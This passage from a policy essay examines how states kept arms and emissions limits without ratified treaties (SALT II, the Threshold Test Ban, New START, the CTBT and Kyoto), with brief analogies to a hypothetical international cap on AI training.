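### Keeping a treaty that the president disliked

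The United States and the Soviet Union both said they would keep to SALT II's terms. The Reagan administration told Moscow in 1981 that it would not ratify the treaty. By the administration's own account, this ended the interim obligation under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and left only a political commitment. Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed", but in May 1982 he said he would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

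In practice, SALT II worked as a freeze, a narrower commitment than the treaty itself. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed, so the treaty would have required it to remove some 250. It never made that cut, and American officials complained only when they thought it had exceeded its starting number.

A freeze was still useful to both sides. It restrained the Soviet Union, which had missile production lines running and could probably have expanded faster than the United States in the early 1980s. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could have carried more than the ten warheads that SALT II allowed. Moscow benefited because the limits forced the United States to choose between multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles, a weapon in which the United States was ahead. Each military could also plan against a force whose size it roughly knew.

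Both the United States and the Soviet Union retired weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* reported in 1986 that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 1,000 missiles and 14 Yankee-class submarines since the early 1970s to stay within the limits of SALT I and SALT II. The United States had destroyed eight Polaris submarines and was retiring its Titan missiles. Many of these weapons were old, and SALT I accounts for part of the total. There is a clearer example of SALT II's effect from June 1985, when Reagan decided to retire the Poseidon submarine Sam Rayburn so that a new Trident submarine would not take the United States over the limit.

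By then Reagan had twice accused the Soviet Union of violating its commitment. His administration said that the SS-25 was a second new type of land-based missile, while Moscow called it an upgrade of an old one. The administration also said that the Soviets were encrypting the radio data sent back by missiles during test flights, which each side used to work out the size and number of warheads of the other's missiles. Encryption was arguably the more serious charge, because it made the other limits harder to check. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Reagan nonetheless decided that mutual restraint "remained in the U.S. interest". SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if it had been ratified, but both sides continued their restraint past that date.

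Staying within the limits was about to become harder for the United States. In *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, the Heritage Foundation calculated that full compliance would require the United States to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads by 1991. The Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 558 missiles, only 112 of them with multiple warheads. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it counts American warheads but Soviet missiles. Still, it explains why conservatives wanted to abandon the limits before the cuts were due.

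On May 26, 1986, Reagan announced that future decisions would depend on the Soviet threat and not on SALT II. He would still dismantle two more Poseidon submarines, which kept the United States within the limits for a few more months (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The United States would then have about 1,190 multiple-warhead missiles. The combined ceiling for these missiles and B-52 bombers fitted for cruise missiles was 1,320, so the 131st such bomber would break it. Retiring one more Poseidon, with its sixteen missiles, would have made room for sixteen more bombers. Reagan chose not to, and the 131st bomber entered service on November 28.

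Moscow announced a week later that it would keep to the limits for the time being. Reagan had also said that the United States would not deploy more launchers or more missile warheads than the Soviet Union, so neither side had reason to expect a sudden build-up. In 1991 the two countries signed START I, which required real reductions.

Carter's sincerity turned out to matter little. The United States stayed within the limits because his successor, Reagan, disliked the treaty but for five years thought abandoning the limits would be worse. A rival's estimate of whether the next government will keep a commitment should therefore depend on whether that government will find the limit useful, even if it would never have signed it.

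### A limit that neither side could measure well

Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From March 1976 it was to forbid underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side ratified it at first, but in 1976 each said it would observe the limit. In the Reagan years the treaty was in "Senate limbo", stuck in arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon puts it in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

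American seismographs could easily detect a Soviet test of that size, but analysts had to infer its yield from the strength of the waves. The usual formula is

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the geology of the site. Seismologists have put a at about 3.92 and b at 0.81 for hard rock in Nevada, and at about 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. A legal test of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who used the Nevada figures would read that as roughly 470 kilotons. The difference arises because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves, so an explosion there looks smaller from a distance.

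American analysts knew about this and corrected for it, but they disagreed over how large the correction should be. The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem and required each side to give the other the yield, depth and location of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the Reagan administration would not ratify without better verification, which the data would have improved.

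In 1984 the administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Two years later the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found the pattern of Soviet testing consistent with the limit. The Soviet Union may well have been observing the limit when the administration thought it was probably violating it.

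State B could make the same mistake about state A's cap on AI training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B's monitoring flags 60% of governments that cheat and 40% of those that comply. If B is initially 50% confident that A is complying, a flag should lower that only to 40%. B's officials may react much more strongly, especially if they already distrusted A.

In 1988 the two governments finally tried out their methods together. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Each team laid a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the end nearest the explosion, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield. Both sides could then compare these readings with the seismic record.

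The joint experiments showed that each side could bring its instruments to the other's most secret test site and get a usable result. They also gave American analysts a Soviet explosion of known size to calibrate their formula against, but they could not establish the yield of any earlier test. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate consented that September by 98 votes to none, and the treaty entered into force on December 11, about seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

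### New START after its inspections ended

Unlike SALT II, New START was ratified, but by 2023 it was operating without inspections. The treaty, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Because it counted the warheads on each missile, it relied on inspectors much more than SALT II's launcher limits would have. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

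In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly wanted its defeat in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's caps. By late March, Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States published one more count, of 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, which was a sign that it was still complying, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The United States then withheld its own data in response to Russia. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Russia was still legally bound by the treaty, but that did not help American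 officials verify its compliance.

New START was due to expire on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a "good idea". Accounts of the U.S. response differ. Trump declined the offer, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale's *Russia says it won't breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026), while *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. The treaty lapsed, and Trump said the United States would seek a better one.

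Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Duma that Russia would keep within the old limits as long as the United States did, and that Washington seemed in no hurry to exceed them. American officials would not make the same promise. Asked on February 17 whether the two sides were quietly observing the caps, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement", according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Yeaw also said that the limits no longer bound the United States.

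*Expiration of New START* (Lavikainen, 2026) advised treating the Russian offer with suspicion. It came without inspections, and Putin gave up little by making it. But it was also conditional on American restraint, and that condition is easier to believe than the promise itself, because Russia would probably want to add warheads if the United States did, whatever Lavrov had said. Washington could therefore use the offer to predict fairly reliably how Russia would respond to an American build-up, but much less reliably what Russia would do if violations could not be detected.

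Neither side appears to have rushed to add warheads. Later in February, Admiral Rich Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said that "nothing's changed" since New START expired, but that whether to put several warheads on each land-based missile was still undecided. TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry* notes that the 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos carry one warhead each and can carry up to three. In principle, the United States could therefore add 800 warheads without building more missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might win the early stages of a race to add warheads. Without inspections or an exchange of data, outsiders cannot confidently tell whether both countries are still under the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

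Talks made little progress over the rest of the year. In August, after six months without the treaty, a Russian source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said on October 20 that Russia saw no grounds for resuming arms control talks with Washington. The same day, however, the Kremlin's spokesman called for renewed dialogue on strategic stability.

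A month later, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. This political commitment to talk gives none of the three much reason to expect restraint from the others.

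### Why restraint lasted

These limits held best when the rival could see the forces they covered. Satellites could count SALT II's launchers, and most disputes were about things satellites could not see, such as the design of a new missile. Seismographs detected nuclear tests but measured their yields poorly, which led to a decade of accusations. New START's warhead cap depended on inspection access that Russia could end with an announcement.

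Seeing a breach helps only if the rival can do something about it in time. Suppose that exceeding a limit gains a state g a year until its rival responds and costs it l a year after that. If the response takes T years, and the state values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, keeping the limit pays when

l/g ≥ (1 − δᵀ)/δᵀ

With δ at 0.9 and a response after one year, the later yearly loss needs to be only 11% of the yearly gain to deter A. If the response takes ten years, the loss has to be 1.87 times the gain. Both superpowers had open production lines or spare warheads, so T was short compared with the decades their missiles stayed in service. The formula also assumes that the early gain does not decide the contest. That was plainly true of one extra B-52, but a training run well above the cap might be decisive, in which case a quick response would deter A much less.

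The rivals' interests also had to match. Under SALT II, each side feared the other's next weapons more than it wanted its own. Those interests match less well now because the United States also wants to limit China's growing arsenal, which a limit shared only with Russia does not cover. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do.

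A sceptic can reply that neither side gave up anything it wanted. American forces were below SALT II's overall limit when Carter signed and could have grown under it. The Soviet Union never made the one large cut the treaty required. Reagan abandoned the limits when they first constrained a programme he cared about. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues similarly that in the later treaties that did reduce warheads, the two countries first decided they could manage with fewer weapons and then wrote down the lower numbers.

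Much of this is right, but the limits may still have had some effect. The Poseidon submarines Reagan retired were still in use. Supporters of SALT II argued in 1986 that both militaries had planned within its ceilings and would probably have deployed more weapons otherwise. Nobody can check that claim directly, but it is plausible because each side's wish for more weapons depended partly on what it expected the other to build. A shared limit can lower both sides' expectations even if neither government would accept it alone. It will not restrain a government that wants to exceed it regardless of what its rival does, and these cases give no evidence that an unratified limit has ever restrained such a government.

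## The nuclear test ban: thirty years of restraint without entry into force

The superpowers kept to most of SALT II's limits for seven years, though neither had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later. None of its signatories has openly tested a nuclear weapon in that time, though in February 2026 the United States accused China, a signatory, of having tested in secret. This record gives governments some reason to trust a rival's signature, but only if the treaty is what stopped the testing.

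### What the treaty bans and who has to ratify it

Under Article I, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", or to help anyone else do so (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The article sets no minimum size and does not define an explosion. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the negotiators agreed it meant any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one other, so the reaction grows by itself. States may still run subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium but the chain reaction dies out. From outside, these experiments can look like the smallest supercritical tests, because such tests release less energy than the chemical explosives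 that start them.

India blocked the treaty text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Seventy-one states signed the treaty on September 24, 1996, the day it opened for signature. They included the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

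The CTBT enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The rule protects each of them from giving up testing while another state capable of building a bomb stays out, but it also gives each a veto. If each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%.

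By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify before it can enter into force. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* lists six signatories that have not ratified or have withdrawn their ratification (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three states that have never signed (India, North Korea and Pakistan).

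The entry-into-force rule makes it harder to tell why China has not ratified, even though no legislature could block its leaders from doing so. Chinese ratification would not bring the treaty into force while the United States stayed out, and China would lose a bargaining point by ratifying first. Rusten recommends that the two countries ratify together.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton called the CTBT "the longest-sought, hardest-fought prize in arms control history". In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against, when approval needed 67 votes. Only 22 treaties in American history have lost a vote on the Senate floor.

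Opponents argued first that the United States might be unable to keep its warheads reliable, or to modernise them, without testing. The government's answer was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulation and laboratory experiments in place of tests, but it had produced few results by 1999. Their other main argument was that rivals would cheat without being caught, and the treaty's monitoring network was then unfinished. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper by an advocate of the treaty, describes the debate as brief and highly partisan. That may be fair, but both doubts were reasonable at the time. The doubt about cheating has proved harder to answer than the one about warheads, which has weakened a good deal since then because the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year that the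 country has no need to test.

Later presidents made no further progress on the treaty. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010 and Obama concentrated on New START. In 2018 Donald Trump's first administration announced that it would not seek ratification, but pledged not to test unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it. Joe Biden supported the treaty without pressing for a vote. The United States did not test under any of them, so each president's opinion of the treaty would have been a poor guide for a rival trying to predict American testing. Administrations of both parties also kept helping to pay for the monitoring network.

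No president has renounced the American signature, so the United States still has whatever obligation customary law places on a signatory before ratification. Lawyers disagree about how much that obligation usually forbids, but in September 2016 the five nuclear powers jointly declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose. The UN Security Council took note of the declaration in a resolution the same month. None of the five could now easily argue that even one test was compatible with its signature.

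### Ten tests in thirty years

The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945, only ten of them after the CTBT opened for signature. The average rate fell from about forty tests a year to one every three years.

| State | Tests | Last test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 715 | 1990 | Signed; ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 |
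| France | 210 | 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |

States that had not signed conducted all ten later tests. This could mean that signing restrained the others, or that the states that still wanted to test chose not to sign. The second explanation is clearly right for India, which opposed the treaty throughout the negotiations and tested less than two years after they ended.

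Three of the five nuclear powers stopped testing years before they signed the treaty, which also counts against giving it all the credit. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990. A protest movement in Kazakhstan then pressed Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site, and in October 1991 the Soviet government announced a one-year moratorium. In response, members of Congress introduced a bill to halt American tests. President George H. W. Bush objected, but the measure became part of a larger spending bill, which he signed in October 1992 while promising to have the halt reversed. He lost the election a month later. A joint American and British test in Nevada, called Icecap, was nearly ready but never took place. Clinton extended the American moratorium in July 1993. American testing therefore stopped because of a law that the president had opposed, not because of a treaty.

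France and China are better evidence for the treaty. In 1995 the nuclear powers promised to conclude a test ban by the end of the following year, as part of the deal that extended the NPT indefinitely. France carried out its last test in January 1996 and China in July, when the negotiations were almost over. Both were probably finishing the tests they needed before the ban. Governments have no reason to hurry like this if they expect to be free to test after signing.

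### Treaty or self-interest

Supporters of the CTBT argue that it turned a set of temporary halts in testing into a norm. *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, a May 2026 joint statement by campaign groups published by the Arms Control Association, credits the treaty with establishing a global taboo that makes new warhead designs harder to develop. A state that tested would risk sanctions and isolation, and would very probably be found out. A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that even experienced nuclear powers would be unlikely, without several more multi-kiloton tests, to deploy strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had tested. Those tests would probably be detectable even if the state tried to hide them.

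The rival explanation is that the leading nuclear powers do not need to test and would be worse off if others did. The United States has data from more than a thousand explosions and advanced computers to make use of it. Russia is in a similar position. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, say that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and could catch up. Rusten makes the same point and adds that China, with only 45 tests, would arguably gain the most from a general return to testing.

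The two explanations can be put into one inequality. An open test pays a state when

g > r + p

where g is what the test adds to its own weapons, r is what it loses when its rivals test in response, and p is the political and economic price that other states make it pay. The self-interest account needs only g and r. The treaty's supporters are making a claim about p. To take some invented numbers, if g is 2 and r is 5 for the United States, it will not test even if p is zero. If g is 6 and r is 3 for China, it will test unless p is at least 3. On these numbers American restraint provides no evidence that the treaty works, while Chinese restraint provides quite a lot.

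Rivals can respond to a secret test only if they discover it. If the chance of discovery is d and a small hidden test is worth h, the test is worthwhile when h > d(r + p). Suppose p is 5 for China, so that r + p is 8, and h is 1. A secret test is then worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below one in eight, so even a strong norm does little to deter tests with yields too small to detect.

The most direct evidence that could separate the two accounts would be a government that refused to test even though its weapons scientists said it had to. The United States has never been in that position, since every annual certification has found testing unnecessary. India has come closer. K. Santhanam, a senior scientist in the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that India's hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its design yield, which would be a strong reason to test again. The Indian government disputed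 this and has kept to its moratorium. India never signed the CTBT, so a signature cannot explain its restraint, but p can be high without one. In 2008 the world's nuclear suppliers opened civilian trade with India partly because of that moratorium, and another test would put the trade at risk.

Governments' own statements also offer evidence of why they refrain from testing. Russian officials have repeatedly promised not to test as long as the United States does not. Because that promise depends on American conduct, not on the treaty's legal status, it suggests that the fear of rivals' tests matters more to Moscow than the norm does. The size of any cheating would be a third kind of evidence. If signatories avoided large tests but carried out tiny ones, the risk of detection would explain much of their restraint. If they avoided both, they would be more likely to have accepted the norm or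 to have no use for testing.

On the evidence so far, self-interest is enough to explain why the United States and Russia have not tested. The treaty probably mattered more for France and China, but it has also helped the other powers indirectly. Each of them refrains partly because it can see that its rivals are refraining, which the treaty's monitoring network makes possible. Soon after signing, the signatories set up an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, which has been installing and running the network's stations ever since without waiting for entry into force. Their yearly payments for those stations reveal more about their intentions than signing did.

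### The event of June 22, 2020

The CTBTO (2026) said on February 17 that 307 of the network's planned 337 facilities had been certified. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

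Its limits became important on February 6, 2026, when US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno addressed the Conference on Disarmament. He said that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden its activity by "decoupling" (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He also repeated an older American charge that Russia had carried out supercritical tests.

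To decouple a test, a state sets off the device inside a large underground chamber, where the empty space muffles the shock. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, compares a decoupled test to a stealth aircraft, which looks small on radar.

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, replied that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). On February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. He saw very little chance that it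 was anything but "a singular explosion" (WBHM, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Floyd then added that the network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, on the morning of the alleged test. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were "far below that level", so the data alone could not establish their cause.

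Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first sounded more reassuring than it should have, because a network that cannot identify explosions this small could not have ruled out a Chinese test of that size. In October 2025, the CTBTO (2025) had gone further, saying that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 500-tonne threshold. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that the threshold is too high to detect weapon-sized explosions set off in a chamber, although newer ways of comparing seismic records can lower it.

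The seismic signal is ambiguous. The formula seismologists use for Semipalatinsk gives about 5 tonnes for a blast of magnitude 2.75 in close contact with the rock. Setting off the blast in a well-built chamber, known as decoupling, can reduce its apparent size by a factor of up to about seventy, so a nuclear test of nearly 400 tonnes could register at the same magnitude. These yields are meaningful only to an order of magnitude, because the formula comes from much larger explosions at another site. A small earthquake could produce the same reading. The American and CTBTO accounts also differ on basic facts. Yeaw described one event at the test site. The CTBTO reported two, roughly 60 kilometres apart by its coordinates, and Rusten puts both more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. These differences weaken the charge but do not refute it, because small events are difficult to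 locate.

Outside experts have not settled the matter. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal that would fit either an explosion or an earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez studied satellite images of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reported that the images neither supported nor disproved the charge, and a test could have taken place outside the area they covered. American officials may have unpublished intelligence, but other governments cannot assess it without seeing it.

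China's ambassador Li Song called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Li spoke six days before Floyd's second statement and relied on the first. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China's later denials did not address the two recorded events.

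If the treaty were in force, a party could ask for an on-site inspection. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council approved, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They would look mainly for radioactive gases seeping out of the ground. One of these, argon-37, has a half-life of 35 days, so inspectors need to arrive within months. Almost sixty half-lives had passed by the time the United States made its charge public. Drilling might still find longer-lived traces, but inspectors would need to know where to drill.

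An inspection would not have guaranteed an answer even in 2020. China might have persuaded enough council members to vote against it, and a small, well-sealed test may leak very little gas. But a state that expects inspectors has to plan for them, which makes a secret test riskier even if no inspection happens. The United States and China both lack this protection against each other because neither has ratified the treaty.

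Governments have looked for substitutes. On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve American detection of decoupled tests. This may help the United States catch a future test, but Russia has questioned similar experiments in the past because it cannot see inside the tunnel either. Rusten suggests that the nuclear powers place neutron detectors at one another's test sites, which could show whether an experiment had become supercritical. They could do this without ratifying anything. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China had raised first. The Russian outlet Vesti reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman denied any such talks were taking place.

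### How the commitment has weakened since 2023

Russia was the first to reverse a formal step. In November 2023, Vladimir Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the CTBT, which Russian officials justified as a way to "maintain parity" with the United States. Russia remained a signatory, kept the domestic laws that put the treaty into effect and said that it would not test unless the United States did. The revocation left Russia's interim obligation unchanged, but it showed rivals that Moscow could undo a ratification within weeks and with few repercussions, and that it no longer saw an advantage in having gone further than Washington.

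In late October 2025, shortly before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced on social media an order "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. He later defended it on television by saying that Russia and China were testing without admitting it. Days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the order meant "non-critical" tests, which the CTBT permits. Trump's vague statement still led Putin to tell officials to prepare options for resuming Russian tests, even though the United States had not changed its conduct.

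On October 31, the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. The vote was 168 to 1, with three abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour. The American delegation said the United States "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for it. The word "currently" matters in law because it makes the statement less than the clear refusal that would end the interim obligation. A rival could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to keep the option of testing without yet giving up the treaty.

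The moratorium among the five powers has held, at least publicly. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in remarks on October 9, 2026 (*The CTBT at 30*) that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American charges against China and Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in September that the United States had not tested in the eleven months since Trump's order, and that Trump had not repeated the order. In December 2026, the treaty was still nine ratifications short of entering into force.

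But DiNanno's February speech made Wright's reassurance less certain. DiNanno said that "an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. If the United States matched what it believes those countries have done, it would carry out very small supercritical explosions, which the CTBT forbids. The network might not be able to identify them, and Russia and China would have no right to inspect the site.

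## Kyoto and other promises made without the votes at home

A president can keep a nuclear test ban without the legislature's help, because the government only has to refrain from setting off its own bombs. Cutting a country's greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, usually takes new laws, because power companies, factories and drivers have to change what they do. If a leader signs such a promise without the votes to pass those laws, or the leader's likely successor opposes it, a rival has to ask whether the state can keep the promise as well as whether the leader means it. A cap on AI training would raise the same problem in any country where private companies do the training.

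### A vote against the treaty before it existed

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which almost every government joined, set no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate binding limits for developed countries only. Bill Clinton's administration accepted this plan, but the Senate opposed it in a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The vote took place on July 25, 1997, less than five months before negotiators finished the new treaty in Kyoto. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 in favour, none against and five not voting.

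In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States "should not be a signatory" to any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The resolution only expressed an opinion, so Clinton could still legally sign such an agreement. Nobody voted against it, so its supporters must have included senators who wanted strong action on climate as well as some who wanted none. Their agreement on what to reject therefore didn't show what the Senate would accept.

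The Kyoto Protocol failed the first condition. It gave the United States a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012, but set no limits for developing countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* put the cut needed to meet the US target at 20% to 30% below where American emissions would otherwise have been, before any credit for forests or for allowances bought abroad.

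The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on November 12, 1998, during talks in Buenos Aires. Vice President Al Gore, in *Statement by Vice President Gore* (1998), promised not to submit the treaty to the Senate without "the meaningful participation of key developing countries". This condition was softer than the Senate's because it covered fewer countries and did not mention scheduled limits. Gore added that signing "imposes no obligations on the United States". That was not quite right, because signing a treaty does impose an obligation, as Ackerman noted in *Global Climate Change* (2002). The United States had a duty not to defeat Kyoto's purpose, but that duty would have done little to stop Americans from burning more coal.

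Only Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take on limits, and Clinton left office without submitting the treaty. His successor, George W. Bush, opposed it in a *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (Bush, 2001), giving the Senate's two grounds and citing the 95–0 vote. Later that month his administration called Kyoto "dead" as a matter of American policy.

### What other governments could have known

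When the United States signed the protocol, other governments could have known almost everything that bore on ratification except who would win the 2000 election. The Senate had publicly voted on its conditions for a treaty more than fifteen months earlier. In a 1997 speech, one senator warned that the terms then under negotiation could not possibly meet those conditions (GovInfo). On the day of the signature, *U.S. Signs Protocol on Greenhouse Gases* (Lobe, 1998) reported that officials had no immediate plans to send the treaty to a hostile Senate. Jennifer Morgan of the environmental group WWF called the signature a "necessary step" but thought a strong domestic programme mattered more, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Late-breaking news*. In February 1999, Britain's deputy prime minister, John Prescott, told Parliament that the government was still working for early ratification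 by all countries, including the United States (Hansard, 1999).

The signature did show that Clinton wanted to keep shaping the rules. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) called the treaty "a work in progress" and said that signing would keep the United States in a strong position to help finish it. The United States got this benefit whether or not it ratified, as with the Rome Statute.

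The United States used its position to ask for large concessions. At talks in The Hague in November 2000, American negotiators wanted credit for the carbon that their country's forests and farmland absorb. The Congressional Research Service put the credit at about 125 million tons of carbon, against a required cut of about 600 million tons. The European Union refused, and the talks collapsed. If the EU had agreed, it would have weakened the treaty for a country that was unlikely to ratify it.

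The American exit also gave Russia and Japan more leverage over the EU. Kyoto could enter into force only once developed countries responsible for at least 55% of the developed world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States produced about 36% of that total and Russia about 17%. Without both, the remaining countries could reach only 47%, so Russia now had a veto. It ratified in November 2004, some months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Japan's ratification had become nearly as important, and at talks in Bonn in July 2001 the other countries let it count forest credits worth about 4% of its base-year emissions towards its promised cut of 6%.

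European governments went ahead with their own emissions cuts whether or not the United States made any. The EU designed its market in emission allowances to operate even if Kyoto never entered into force. This was reasonable because a country that cuts emissions alone may lose some trade but little security. State B would find it harder to keep to a cap on AI training while state A ignored it.

### Whether ratification made a difference

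The United States missed the target it had signed by a wide margin. The table gives approximate averages, leaving out forests and bought allowances.

| Country | Kyoto target | Average emissions, 2008–2012 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | +9% | Signed, never ratified |
| Canada | −6% | +18% | Ratified in 2002, left in 2012 |
| Japan | −6% | +1% | Ratified in 2002 |
| EU's 15 older members | −8% | −12% | Ratified in 2002 |
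| Australia | +8% | +3% | Ratified only in 2007 |
| Russia | 0% | −35% | Ratified in 2004 |

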